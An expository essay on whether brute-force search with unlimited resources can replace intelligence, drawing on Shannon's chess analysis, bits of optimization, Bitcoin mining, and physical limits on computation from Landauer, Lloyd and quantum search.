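# Whether unlimited brute-force search can replace intelligence in reaching narrow targets

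## What a brute-force search is and how narrow a target can be

A brute-force search tries candidates one after another until one passes a test. For example, a thief can open a four-digit bicycle lock by starting at 0000 and working upward. The thief needs time but no insight into the lock, and will eventually open it because there are only ten thousand possible combinations. Computer scientists usually treat the method as a last resort because the number of candidates tends to multiply with each element added to a problem. Its main advantage is that a search through every candidate cannot miss the best one.

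Engineers and chess masters reach results that chance would almost never produce. Would a brute-force search with enough time, memory and energy reach all the same results, or does an intelligent agent contribute something that no number of trials can replace?

### Poe and Shannon on chess

Two writers 114 years apart gave opposite answers for chess. In 1836 the American author Edgar Allan Poe watched an exhibition of the Turk, a mechanical figure that sat at a large cabinet and played chess against all comers. Its owner, Johann Maelzel, presented it as an automaton. Poe's essay on it appeared that April in the Southern Literary Messenger, and *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997) reprints it.

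Poe compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine. He argued that wheels can be arranged to do arithmetic because each step follows inevitably from the one before, whereas no chess move necessarily follows from another. Different spectators would advise different moves, and the opponent's choices would disrupt any fixed sequence. Poe concluded that the Turk was "regulated by mind, and by nothing else", and thought this could be proved without examining the machine. The comparison was a little unfair to machines. According to History of Information's *Edgar Allan Poe Explains the Operation of von Kempelen's Turk*, the Babbage engine Poe had in mind could only compute short mathematical tables. Babbage later designed a different engine that could use the result of one operation to determine its next step.

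Poe was right that the Turk had a chess master hidden inside it, but wrong that no mechanism could cope with an opponent's will. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a mechanical procedure for playing the game perfectly. Chess has no element of chance and both players see the whole board, so with best play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. To find out which, the procedure lists every legal move, then every reply the opponent could make, and continues until every line of play has ended. Every line does end, because the rules declare a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon put the longest possible game at 6,350 moves. The procedure then works backwards from the final positions, counting a position as a forced win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.

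Chess has too many lines of play for a machine to search them all. A typical position offers about thirty legal moves, so one move by White and one by Black give roughly a thousand possibilities, and forty such pairs give 10^120 lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 10^106 years. He also considered a "dictionary" that held the right move for each of the roughly 10^43 possible positions, and dismissed it as equally impractical.

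Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a pure machine because it sometimes lost. He held that a pure machine would always win, since the principle that let it win one game would, with some extension, let it win them all. Shannon called this a clear non sequitur, and it is one for any machine that someone might actually build. But Poe was nearly right about a machine with unlimited time, because the full search that finds one forced win will find every forced win without any new idea. Even that machine would not be guaranteed to win every game, since chess may well be a draw with best play. Poe did not consider how much computation the search would take.

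A person can know how to solve a problem without being able to run the solution. Poe had no solution to chess. Shannon had one, but nobody could run it, and a practical method took decades more. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 without the full search. It relied partly on ideas that Shannon's paper lacked, such as alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move.

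### Spaces, targets and tests

The *outcome space* of a search is the set of all candidates or results it could in principle produce, such as the ten thousand combinations of a bicycle lock. The *target* is the part of that space that counts as success, and it is narrow when it makes up a tiny fraction of the whole. The *test* is the procedure that determines whether a candidate lies in the target, such as tugging on the lock's shackle.

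A search is *brute-force* when it tries candidates in a fixed or random order and uses nothing from its failures except the fact that they failed. It is *guided* when it uses structure in the space, or feedback from earlier trials, to decide what to try next or what to skip. Suppose a lock has four wheels of ten digits each, and each wheel catches slightly at the correct digit. A thief who notices this can set the wheels one at a time and needs at most forty trials instead of ten thousand.

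A brute-force search can take a long time because there are many candidates or because each one takes long to test, and the difference matters. In chess, White has only twenty possible first moves, but testing them all means searching 10^120 lines of play. The lock has many possible combinations, but each takes only a second to test.

Shannon's two designs for a practical chess program show how guidance can reduce the search. The simpler design, type A, followed every line of play for a fixed number of moves and then scored the resulting positions with a rough formula (a queen is worth nine pawns, a rook five, and so on). Looking three moves ahead for each side would mean scoring about a billion positions, which would take more than sixteen minutes per move at a microsecond each, and the program would still play weakly. The type B design followed only forceful lines, such as checks and captures,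 and stopped where the position had settled down. Human masters are far more selective. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master, thinking aloud, looked at sixteen variations and a total of 44 positions before choosing a move. Since the possibilities grow a thousandfold with each pair of moves, Shannon remarked, "a little selection goes a long way" towards improving on blind trial and error.

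For some games, guidance can remove the need for search altogether. Shannon's paper describes such a rule for Nim, in which players take matches from piles. If the number of matches in each pile is written in binary, one above the other, and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. A machine with that rule plays perfectly without searching beyond its next move. Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a rule for chess.

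### Measuring how narrow a target is

"Narrow" needs a number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, supplied one in a series of essays in the autumn of 2008. The method in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) starts from a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the search reached, and divide by the number of outcomes in the whole space. The result is the probability that a random pick would have done as well. Take the reciprocal, then the base-2 logarithm, and the answer is the search's *bits of optimization*:

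bits = log2 (size of the space ÷ number of outcomes at least as good)

Suppose a search reaches the single best of 1,048,576 equally likely outcomes. Only one outcome is at least that good, so the ratio of all outcomes to those at least as good is 1,048,576, or 2 to the power of 20, and the search scores 20 bits. If it had stopped at the fourth-best outcome, the ratio would have been 2 to the power of 18, and the score 18 bits. Each additional bit halves the size of the target, so an outcome halfway up the ranking scores one bit and the worst outcome scores none.

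The bicycle lock comes to a little over 13 bits. Shannon's paper gives a much narrower target in a footnote. He put the chance that random legal moves would beat Mikhail Botvinnik, then the world chess champion, at around 10^-75, or about 249 bits.

The score depends on which possibilities the space includes. Yudkowsky's example in the earlier essay *Optimization* (2008) is a Toyota Corolla. Working cars are so rare among all the ways of arranging the car's 10^29 or so atoms that someone drawing arrangements at random would wait many times the age of the universe to get even a wagon. Compared only with other running vehicles, the Corolla is just fairly good. The same car therefore gets very different scores in the two spaces, and a figure in bits means little until someone states the space and how likely each outcome would be by chance. Yudkowsky also grants that nobody can calculate the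 figure exactly for most real problems, so it works better as a definition of what a search achieves than as a way to measure it.

### Why the number of trials matters

The formula does not include the number of trials. To find the single best outcome among 1,048,576, a search that goes through the space in a fixed order needs about 524,000 trials on average. Someone who can find out, at each step, which half of the remaining outcomes contains the target needs only twenty questions. Both searches reach the same outcome and score 20 bits.

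A reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts evaluations, time or resources, the "best" algorithm is usually an exhaustive search. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* later distinguished power, which an observer can see in the results, from effort, which depends on how the searcher works inside. If we measure only power, brute force is as good as any other method, and the question of whether it can replace intelligence is already answered.

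A sharper example came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). One task is to produce ten million binary digits in which no two neighbours differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so the target is worth 9,999,999 bits, yet a program of a few lines can produce one. Another task is to produce ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when a computer reads them as an audio file. Vastly more strings qualify, so this target is worth fewer bits, but the song is plainly harder to write. Yudkowsky answered that identical digits seem easy because a person sees the short program immediately and doesn't notice the work of inventing it. For someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether each had passed, identical digits would be harder to produce than a song.

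That answer seems right, and it shows that the bits measure how hard a target is to find for a searcher who knows nothing about it. A random search for a target of *b* bits needs about 2 to the power of *b* trials on average, so every extra bit doubles the number of trials. A guided search can need fewer only by using knowledge of the target or the space, or feedback along the way.

### Intelligence as efficiency

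Yudkowsky's remedy was to define intelligence as "efficient optimization". In *Optimization*, he proposed measuring it by dividing the bits of optimization by the resources used, or else by counting how much earlier optimization went into making the searcher. By this standard evolution is stupid, even though it produced butterflies, because human engineers get results with vastly less time and material.

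The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* he called the division "handwaving" and allowed that there might be no single scale, only a partial ordering in which one mind beats another if it does better with the same resources. In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion, so their ratios of bits to operations are the same. But a random search at one operation per trial would also need about a trillion operations to achieve 40 bits, so the first mind may be doing no better than random search. For 80 bits, a random search would need about 10^24 operations, roughly 600 billion times as many as the second mind used. Comparing each mind with a random search for the same target is therefore more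 informative than the ratio, which doesn't show this difference.

The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had reached a related view in 1976, drawing on two decades of experience with programs that played games and proved theorems. On their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test. The danger is that the number of candidates can grow exponentially. With thirty options at each step, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences of ten steps. They said the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion through *heuristic search*, which uses information about the problem to choose what to generate next.

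Newell and Simon's simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. One could substitute numbers for X until one fits, or subtract CX and B from both sides and divide by A − C. Every step of the second method leads towards the answer, so there are no failed trials. Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search is not a measure of intelligence. The strongest chess players of the time seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while chess programs sometimes explored a million or more.

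They also stated that intelligence helps only if the solutions form some sort of pattern in the space, the searcher can detect that pattern, and the generator acts on it. If the solutions are scattered at random, there is no pattern to use, so no searcher can do better than any other except by luck, and brute force trivially replaces intelligence.

In another example, the two methods reach the same answer. Removing two diagonally opposite corners from a chessboard leaves 62 squares, and the problem is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover them. Someone with enough patience could try every arrangement and find that none works. Someone else might notice that the missing corners have the same colour, which leaves 30 squares of that colour and 32 of the other, while each domino always covers one of each. This argument also applies to a board of any even size, whereas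 the search settles the question only for the board that was searched.

### Limited and unlimited searches

Newell and Simon confined their account to systems with scarce computing resources. They mentioned, but set aside, an imaginary system that could explore an exponentially growing tree in parallel, taking no longer over each new level than over the last. Such a system would have no explosion in search time to avert. They give a good argument for why a limited searcher needs intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether an unlimited one would.

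The question therefore has two versions. A *physically bounded* search has only the time, matter and energy that a real universe supplies, which limits the number of trials. An *unbounded* search has any finite amount of time and memory it needs, however large. An unbounded search would play chess perfectly, while a machine at Shannon's speed would never get to its first move. Nobody will ever run an unbounded search, but the idea helps separate problems that only need more computation from problems that nobody knows how to state. Faster hardware will not help a person who, like Poe, cannot describe a procedure even for an unlimited computer.

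A search allowed any finite number of trials is also more limited than it may sound. A search through the whole numbers for one with some property will find it after finitely many trials if it exists, but will otherwise run forever without establishing that there is no such number.

Efficiency does not settle either version of the question. If intelligence is efficiency by definition, a brute-force search is unintelligent however often it succeeds, but it may still reach the target. Other definitions ignore efficiency, and some of them might count a search that never failed as intelligent. Replacement depends on whether the search reaches the target, which is usually harder than it is in chess. The rules of chess specify every legal move, so no candidate is missing, and they define checkmate, so the test is exact. The output is a move, which anyone who knows the game can play.

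Most of what people want from engineers and scientists does not come with this much already in place. More resources allow more trials, up to the limit set by physics. It is less clear what more resources achieve when the search space has structure that a guided search could exploit, or when nobody has written down the test. If the candidates are computer programs, some may run forever without producing a result to test. Somebody must also find the answer in the output, understand it and act on it.

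## How many trials time, memory and energy can buy

A random search needs about 2^b trials on average to hit a target of *b* bits, because each trial succeeds with probability *p* = 2^−b. After a failed trial the search is back where it started, so the average number of trials *E* satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 2^b. Individual searches vary a lot around that average. The chance of success after 2^b trials is about 63%, and reaching 99% takes about 4.6 times as many trials. Going through the space in a fixed order avoids repeats, which roughly halves the average, a saving of one bit, when only one candidate qualifies.

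By the same law, *R* trials yield log2 *R* bits. Doubling the number of trials adds one bit, whether the search has already made a thousand trials or a trillion trillion. A thousandfold increase adds about ten bits, and a millionfold increase adds about twenty. If each trial takes a million steps of computation, a fixed number of steps yields about twenty fewer bits than if each trial took one step.

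### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is probably the largest brute-force search anyone has run. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's public ledger, which also serves as a record of the search. A miner takes the block's 80-byte header, changes a number in it, and runs the header through SHA-256 twice. SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any input into 256 bits. If the result, read as a number, falls below a threshold, the miner wins the block. Otherwise the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows how to predict which headers will give a low result, so each attempt is effectively a random draw.

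Finding a Bitcoin block takes an average of 2^32 times the network's "difficulty" figure in attempts, or hashes. Every 2,016 blocks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block arrives about every ten minutes. In January 2009 the difficulty was 1, which made a block a 32-bit target. In October 2025 it was about 150 trillion, which made a block a 79-bit target that took around 6.4 × 10^23 hashes to reach. The network was then making a little over 10^21 hashes per second.

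Sixteen years of investment in specialised chips and power stations had therefore extended the search by 47 bits. All the mining from 2009 to the end of 2025 comes to a little under 10^29 hashes, enough to cover about 96 bits in a single search. A network making 10^21 trials per second would need roughly ten billion years to try every 128-bit key.

### Trading memory for time

Enumeration takes a great deal of time but almost no memory. A machine that tries every 256-bit key needs only a 256-bit counter, a copy of the test and some working space, because it can discard each failed key immediately. A *lookup table*, which stores the output for every possible input, gives results at once, but a table for 256-bit inputs needs about 10^77 entries.

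A codebreaker who expects to attack the same cipher many times can use a compromise between the two. Hellman (1980) described the classic one in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*. It assumes that the codebreaker can get one fixed message encrypted with the unknown key. Long before that, the codebreaker picks a random key, encrypts the fixed message with it, turns the result into another key by a simple rule, and repeats these steps to build a long chain of keys. The codebreaker stores only the first and last keys in the chain.

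When an encrypted message arrives, the codebreaker turns it into a key by the same rule and builds a chain from there. If the chain reaches one of the stored end points, the codebreaker goes back to the stored beginning of that end point's chain and works forward again. The key just before the point where the message's chain joins the stored one is usually the key that encrypted the message. Two chains that meet will follow the same path from then on and waste storage, so the method uses many tables, each with a different rule for turning results into keys.

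For a cipher with *N* possible keys, each attack takes about N^(2/3) operations and N^(2/3) words of memory. DES, the American encryption standard of the time, had about 7 × 10^16 possible 56-bit keys, so N^(2/3) is about 170 billion. Hellman estimated that each solution would cost between $1 and $100.

But the preparation takes *N* operations, as many as a complete brute-force search. Later searches can reuse those trials, but the first success takes just as much work. The trade-off soon saves work for someone with many keys to find, but not for someone who wants a single new thing.

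Researchers have improved the method only modestly since 1980. The time *T* and memory *M* of Hellman's attack satisfy *TM*² ≈ *N*², so doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter. *Prism Tables* (2026) lowers the *N*² term by a factor of log *N*, the first improvement of its kind for most settings. Much better methods may still exist. According to *Non-Adaptive Cryptanalytic Time-Space Lower Bounds via a Shearer-like Inequality for Permutations* (2025), the best proven limit is only that *TM* must be at least about *N*. With *N*^(2/3) words of memory, that limit would allow an attack in as few as *N*^(1/3) operations.

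### Computing with very little memory

Long computations can run in surprisingly little memory. Williams (2025), in *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, proved that any computation taking *t* steps can run in memory of order √(t log t). The theorem applies to multitape Turing machines, a standard model of a computer whose memory consists of several long tapes. The previous best figure, from 1975, was t/log t. For a computation of a trillion steps, and ignoring constant factors, the requirement falls from about 25 billion memory cells to about six million.

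The proof cuts the computation into blocks of *b* steps. Each block depends only on the results of a few earlier blocks, so the final result sits at the root of a tree of dependencies up to t/b levels deep. Williams evaluated this tree with a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz had recently found. It reuses the same working memory at every level, whereas the obvious method stores a block's worth of results at each level and saves no memory. The Cook and Mertz method needs about *b* cells for the current block and about log b for each level of the tree. The total, b + (t/b) log b, is smallest when *b* is close to √(t log t).

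Williams's method saves memory but takes much more time. It recomputes the same blocks repeatedly, and one operation inside it takes time exponential in *b*. For the trillion-step computation, the number of steps would have something like a million digits or more. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) describes a variant that takes time exponential in √t, which is still far too slow to be practical. The variant also has to borrow a huge amount of memory that already holds other data and restore that data afterwards.

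The theorem changes less for brute-force search than it might seem. A search through 2^n candidates already needs only an *n*-bit counter, which is far less than the square root of its running time. Williams's result matters only if a single test is a long computation that needs a lot of memory, such as a detailed simulation. An unbounded search could then use less memory by running for longer, but a physically bounded search would be saving memory it has by using time it lacks.

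Williams could not extend the theorem to ordinary random-access computers, which can jump to any memory location at any step. For machines that toss coins and may occasionally err, Ben Daniel's *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)* (2026) obtains a much smaller memory saving, to about t/√(log t). But a brute-force search doesn't need to toss coins, because it can go through its candidates in order.

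### How fast matter can compute

Time is therefore the main constraint, and physics limits how many steps fit into it. A computer has to change from one distinguishable state to another in order to do anything. The Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics, gives the minimum time for that change as πħ/2E, where *E* is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level and ħ is Planck's reduced constant. A computer with energy *E* can therefore perform at most

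operations per second = 2E/πħ

The physicist Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a hypothetical one-kilogram computer that devotes its entire mass-energy, mc², to computing. It could perform at most 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second. Using more processors doesn't help, because splitting the energy between *N* of them makes each one *N* times slower. If each trial took one operation, this machine could run enough trials to cover 168 bits in its first second, but only 193 bits in a full year.

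In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd extended the same calculation to everything within the volume that light has had time to cross since the Big Bang. He multiplied that volume by the density of matter, converted the mass to energy, and applied the speed limit over the age of the universe. The total is about 10^120 operations. The matter and radiation involved could store about 10^90 bits, or about 10^120 if gravity can store information too. Lloyd treats the second figure as provisional because physicists have no complete quantum theory of gravity.

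At one operation per trial, 10^120 trials amount to about 399 bits of search. The estimate is deliberately rough, but an error of a factor of ten either way would change the result by only 3.3 bits. A more realistic test, taking a million operations per trial, would reduce it to 379 bits.

By coincidence, 10^120 is also Shannon's figure for the number of lines of play in chess. If every operation the universe could have performed since the Big Bang had been used to examine a different chess game, all the games would have been examined by about now.

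The memory limit is just as restrictive for lookup tables. A table of 10^90 bits could hold a yes-or-no answer to every possible 299-bit question, but could not do the same for longer questions. The table some philosophers have imagined, with replies to every possible conversation, would be far too large to store.

### Monkeys and typewriters

In an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, each random symbol is worth log2 27, or about 4.75 bits. A budget of 399 bits is enough to produce one particular string of about 84 characters, a little more than a line of print.

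In 2024 the Sydney researchers Stephen Woodcock and Jay Falletta calculated what monkeys typing at random could produce with limited numbers and time. They assumed 200,000 chimpanzees, roughly the world's present population, each pressing one of 30 keys every second until the universe ends in about 10^100 years. One chimpanzee would have about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its lifetime. All the chimpanzees together would almost certainly never type the complete works of Shakespeare.

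Their assumptions give about 6 × 10^112 keystrokes. Each keystroke can begin a new attempt, so the chimpanzees make enough attempts to search for a target of about 375 bits, or 76 characters on their 30-key machines. That is eight characters fewer than the limit for Lloyd's universe, although the chimpanzees have vastly more time. Shakespeare's works run to several million characters, so the exact number of chimpanzees hardly matters. Even a specific page of 2,000 characters is a target of about 9,500 bits.

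The calculation applies to one exact text. A search that accepted any good play would have a much wider target, but it would need a way to recognize one.

### What it costs to erase a bit

Lloyd's 10^120 leaves out a cost that ordinary computers pay all the time. In the early 1960s Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing a bit must release heat. The laws of physics preserve information, so when a computer resets a bit to zero, whatever the bit recorded has to go somewhere, and it ends up in the random motion of the surroundings. The minimum energy per erased bit is

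E = k_B T ln 2

where *T* is the temperature of the surroundings and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10^−21 joules. Current electronics come nowhere near it. Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, put the cost of one operation in a modern 5-nanometre transistor at about 10^−16 joules, which is some 35,000 times the minimum. Closing that gap entirely would buy a search on the same energy about 15 more bits.

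Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, used Landauer's principle to work out the least energy that a conventional computer needs to guess a secret key. Adding one to a binary counter flips two bits on average, and Riedinger reckons that one of the two has to be reset. Each guess therefore costs at least one erasure, even if testing the guess costs none. The minimum energy to find an *n*-bit key with probability *P* in time *t* is about

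E = 2^n P (k_B T ln 2 + h/4t)

plus a tiny amount for setting up the machine. Here *h* is Planck's constant, and the second term in the brackets is the Margolus–Levitin limit, since a machine that makes more guesses in the same time needs more energy to run that fast. For long searches this term is negligible. Over five billion years, erasing the bit costs around 10^28 times as much.

In Riedinger's first case, a 65-megawatt data centre spends five years searching for one 128-bit key at room temperature. Even with perfect hardware, it would have only about a 1% chance of finding it.

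The second case uses all the light that the Sun will emit in its remaining five billion years or so, and lets the computer shed its heat into space at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. That is enough energy for roughly 3 × 10^66 guesses, or 221 bits, which gives a chance of about 3 in 10^11 of finding a 256-bit key. Shannon estimated that beating Botvinnik at chess with random legal moves was a 249-bit target, so the energy would very probably run out before a win, even if playing a whole game took no more energy than adding one to a counter.

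### Reversible computers and their errors

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that lose information. An AND gate loses information because an output of 0 could come from three different pairs of inputs. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can do any computation using only reversible operations, so in principle a search need not use energy to erase information on every trial. It still needs energy to run quickly, but it can recover that energy at the end.

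This is why Lloyd's figure is so much larger than any from Landauer's formula. If every operation erased a bit at today's background temperature, all the matter that Riedinger counts within reach would supply enough energy for only about 10^92 operations. That limit isn't permanent, because erasing a bit can take less energy in colder surroundings and the universe is slowly cooling.

Real machines make errors, however, and correcting an error is irreversible. Reilly and Lloyd point out that a reversible or quantum computer needs a supply of blank bits to detect errors, and fills them with noise that it must eventually erase. The energy this takes grows in proportion to the length of the computation, however small the error rate. A reversible search can therefore beat the erasure limit by a wide margin only if it almost never makes an error.

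### Quantum search

On a quantum computer, the number of tests needed to search *N* candidates can grow with √N rather than N. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm starts with a quantum state in which every candidate has the same *amplitude*, 1/√N. The chance of observing a candidate is the square of its amplitude. Each round applies the test to the whole state, which flips the sign of the correct candidate's amplitude, and then reflects every amplitude about the average. In the early rounds, this raises the correct amplitude by about 2/√N each time. After about (π/4)√N rounds, it is close to 1, and a measurement will almost certainly give the right answer.

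For a target of *b* bits, Grover's algorithm therefore needs about 2^(b/2) rounds rather than 2^b. Finding the single best outcome among 1,048,576 takes about 800 rounds, compared with 524,000 trials for an ordinary search in a fixed order. Riedinger cites a 1999 proof by Christof Zalka that Grover's algorithm is optimal, meaning that no quantum algorithm can do fundamentally better if it can only apply the test. So a quantum computer doubles the number of bits that can be reached in a given number of steps, but the steps needed still grow exponentially with the number of bits.

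Grover's algorithm is also reversible, apart from setting up the machine and reading out the answer. Landauer's principle therefore puts almost no limit on it, and Riedinger had to derive a different one. A quantum search for an *n*-bit key needs energy and time whose product is at least about

W × t = (π/2) ħ √(2^n)

A slower search can thus use less energy, unlike one on a conventional computer that uses most of its energy to erase information. By this limit, a perfect quantum computer drawing 6.5 kilowatts could find a 128-bit key in under a nanosecond. Nobody knows how to build anything like it, but the energy requirement alone doesn't rule it out.

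Riedinger then estimated the largest search possible with all the matter we could ever reach. Because the expansion of the universe is speeding up, we can never reach anything beyond a certain distance. The ordinary and dark matter within that distance is equivalent to about 4.6 × 10^69 joules. A single quantum computer that used all of it for 10^14 years, until stars are expected to stop forming, could reliably find a key of about 830 bits. Losing nine-tenths of the energy while collecting it would shorten that key by less than 1%.

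This result is simply related to Lloyd's. Rearranging Riedinger's formula gives √(2^n) = 2Wt/πħ, where the right-hand side is exactly the Margolus–Levitin limit on the number of operations. For the energy and time in Riedinger's example, that limit is about 9 × 10^124 operations, or 415 bits. Because Grover's algorithm needs only about √(2^n) operations to search 2^n possibilities, the same limit allows a search of 830 bits.

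The following table applies these formulas to several budgets under the most favourable assumptions, which are perfect hardware and one step or one erased bit per trial.

| Energy and time | Type of search | Steps | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 megawatts for 5 years | One erasure per trial, at room temperature | 4 × 10^36 | 121 |
| The Sun's remaining output | One erasure per trial, at 2.7 K | 3 × 10^66 | 221 |
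| All matter inside the cosmic horizon | One erasure per trial, at 2.7 K | 2 × 10^92 | 306 |
| The universe's history so far | Reversible | 10^120 | 399 |
| All matter inside the cosmic horizon, for 10^14 years | Reversible | 9 × 10^124 | 415 |
| All matter inside the cosmic horizon, for 10^14 years | Quantum | 9 × 10^124 | 830 |

Lloyd's estimate covers the matter that light could have reached since the Big Bang, while Riedinger's covers the matter that can still be reached, over a period ten thousand times as long. This difference in scope changes the limit by only 16 bits. Whether each trial erases a bit has a larger effect, and whether the search is quantum has the largest.

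The last row is also the least realistic. Riedinger assumes that the machine makes no errors, on the grounds that physics sets no minimum error rate. At today's background temperature, the cosmic energy budget would be enough to correct at most about one error in every 5 × 10^32 steps, even if each correction erased only one bit. The calculation also leaves out the time signals take to cross the machine and the risk that it would collapse into a black hole.

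### Running the computer on a different clock

Relativity seems to offer a way round the time limit. A person who accelerates away and comes back ages less than a computer left at home, so the computer can search for longer than the person has to wait. In some solutions of Einstein's equations, called Malament–Hogarth spacetimes, a computer could run forever while an observer waits only a finite time to learn the result. The observer could even find out that the search never succeeds, because no signal would arrive in that time.

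Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, argue that quantum effects limit how much an observer can speed up a computation by accelerating. An accelerating observer experiences empty space as warm, and greater acceleration makes it hotter. In flat space, an observer who can survive a temperature *T* for a time τ can gain a speed-up of at most e^(πTτ), in units that set the usual physical constants to 1. Borsten and Kim find similar limits in several curved spacetimes.

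At room temperature, the limit would allow the speed-up to multiply by *e* about 10^14 times every second, so it rules out infinite running time but very little else. Even with a different clock, the computer still has to perform every trial and needs the same energy to do so.

### When the searcher can read the test

All these figures assume that the searcher can only submit candidates and see whether they pass, but often the test is a piece of mathematics that anyone can examine. In the *satisfiability* problem, for example, the task is to assign true or false to each of *n* variables so that a formula is true. A brute-force search tries all 2^n combinations. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a list of conditions, or clauses, that each involve at most three variables.

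Faster methods for 3-SAT have existed for decades, but until recently the time they took always grew exponentially with *n*. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this was unavoidable, a claim known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the new algorithms take time 2^O(n log log n/√log n), so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The paper also argues that a weaker hypothesis from 1990 remains plausible, which implies that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a smaller power of *n*, such as n^0.99.

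In *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026) extended the improvement beyond logical formulas to any search in which a multitape Turing machine can guess a solution and check it within *t* steps. Trying every guess takes up to about 2^t trials, while their method takes time 2^O(t/√log t). They also note that no such general speed-up is possible when the check relies on a random function that the searcher can query but not inspect, so the 2^b law still holds for tests of that kind.

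Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm is not faster than the best older methods on any formula that could physically exist. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated that, after several improvements and in the most favourable case, it overtakes them at about 2^420 clauses. By Lloyd's estimate, the universe has not yet performed enough operations to write down a formula that long.

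## What exhaustive searches have achieved

There are 2^7825 ways to divide the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 into two groups. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that every one of them leaves three numbers with a² + b² = c² in the same group. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores. It can't have tried every division, because even a quantum computer that used all the matter within reach could search only about 2^830 possibilities.

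Two of the three, Heule and Kullmann, still described the result as brute force. In *The Science of Brute Force* (2017), they apply the term to any method that "at least implicitly explores all possibilities", and acknowledge that trying the divisions one by one would have been hopeless. A search can be exhaustive in this broader sense and still be guided. Several other famous results also came from searches of this kind, though the number of candidates the computers actually went through varied greatly.

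### Nine numbers and two colours

Heule and Kullmann explain the method with a smaller problem. The task is to colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue so that no three different numbers with a + b = c are all the same colour. The numbers from 1 to 8 can be coloured this way, with 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue. With nine numbers there are 512 colourings, and a brute-force search would try them all and find that none works.

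A much shorter way is to reason about many colourings at once. Suppose that 1 and 3 are both blue. Then 2 must be red, because 1 + 2 = 3, and 4 must be red, because 1 + 3 = 4. Since 2 + 4 = 6, 6 must be blue. That forces 7 to be red (1 + 6 = 7) and 9 to be red (3 + 6 = 9). But 2 + 7 = 9, so 2, 7 and 9 cannot all be red. This rules out every colouring with 1 and 3 both blue, which is 128 colourings, since the other seven numbers can each be red or blue.

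If 1 is blue and 3 is red, nothing follows immediately, so the search has to split the case again by choosing a colour for 5. Three cases then cover every colouring in which 1 is blue:

| Assumed colours | Forced colours | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 blue | 2, 4, 7 and 9 red; 6 blue | 2 + 7 = 9, all red |
| 1 and 5 blue, 3 red | 4 and 6 red; 2 and 7 blue | 2 + 5 = 7, all blue |
| 1 blue, 3 and 5 red | 2 and 8 blue; 6 and 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9, all red |

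Swapping red and blue throughout turns these into the three cases in which 1 is red. The search therefore needs six cases instead of 512, or three if it uses the symmetry between the colours. It also helps to colour 1 first, because 1 appears in more of the sums than any other number, so fixing its colour forces more of the other colours.

### The Pythagorean triples problem

The 2016 problem has the same form, but with a² + b² = c² in place of a + b = c. Three whole numbers that satisfy this equation, such as 3, 4 and 5, are called a Pythagorean triple. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could determine whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a triple. Heule and colleagues showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but impossible once 7,825 is included.

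A computer can find a valid division of the first 7,824 numbers in about a minute, but proving that none exists for the first 7,825 took about 35,000 hours of processor time, because the proof had to cover every possibility.

Heule and colleagues first simplified the problem. Only 6,494 of the numbers belong to any triple, so the rest can go in either group. If a number belongs to just one triple, the search can ignore that triple, since the number can always go in whichever group splits it. Removing a triple may leave other numbers in only one, so the program repeated the step until 3,745 numbers remained. The two groups are interchangeable, so they also fixed the group of the most frequently occurring number, 2,520. This left 2^3744 divisions, still far too many to try.

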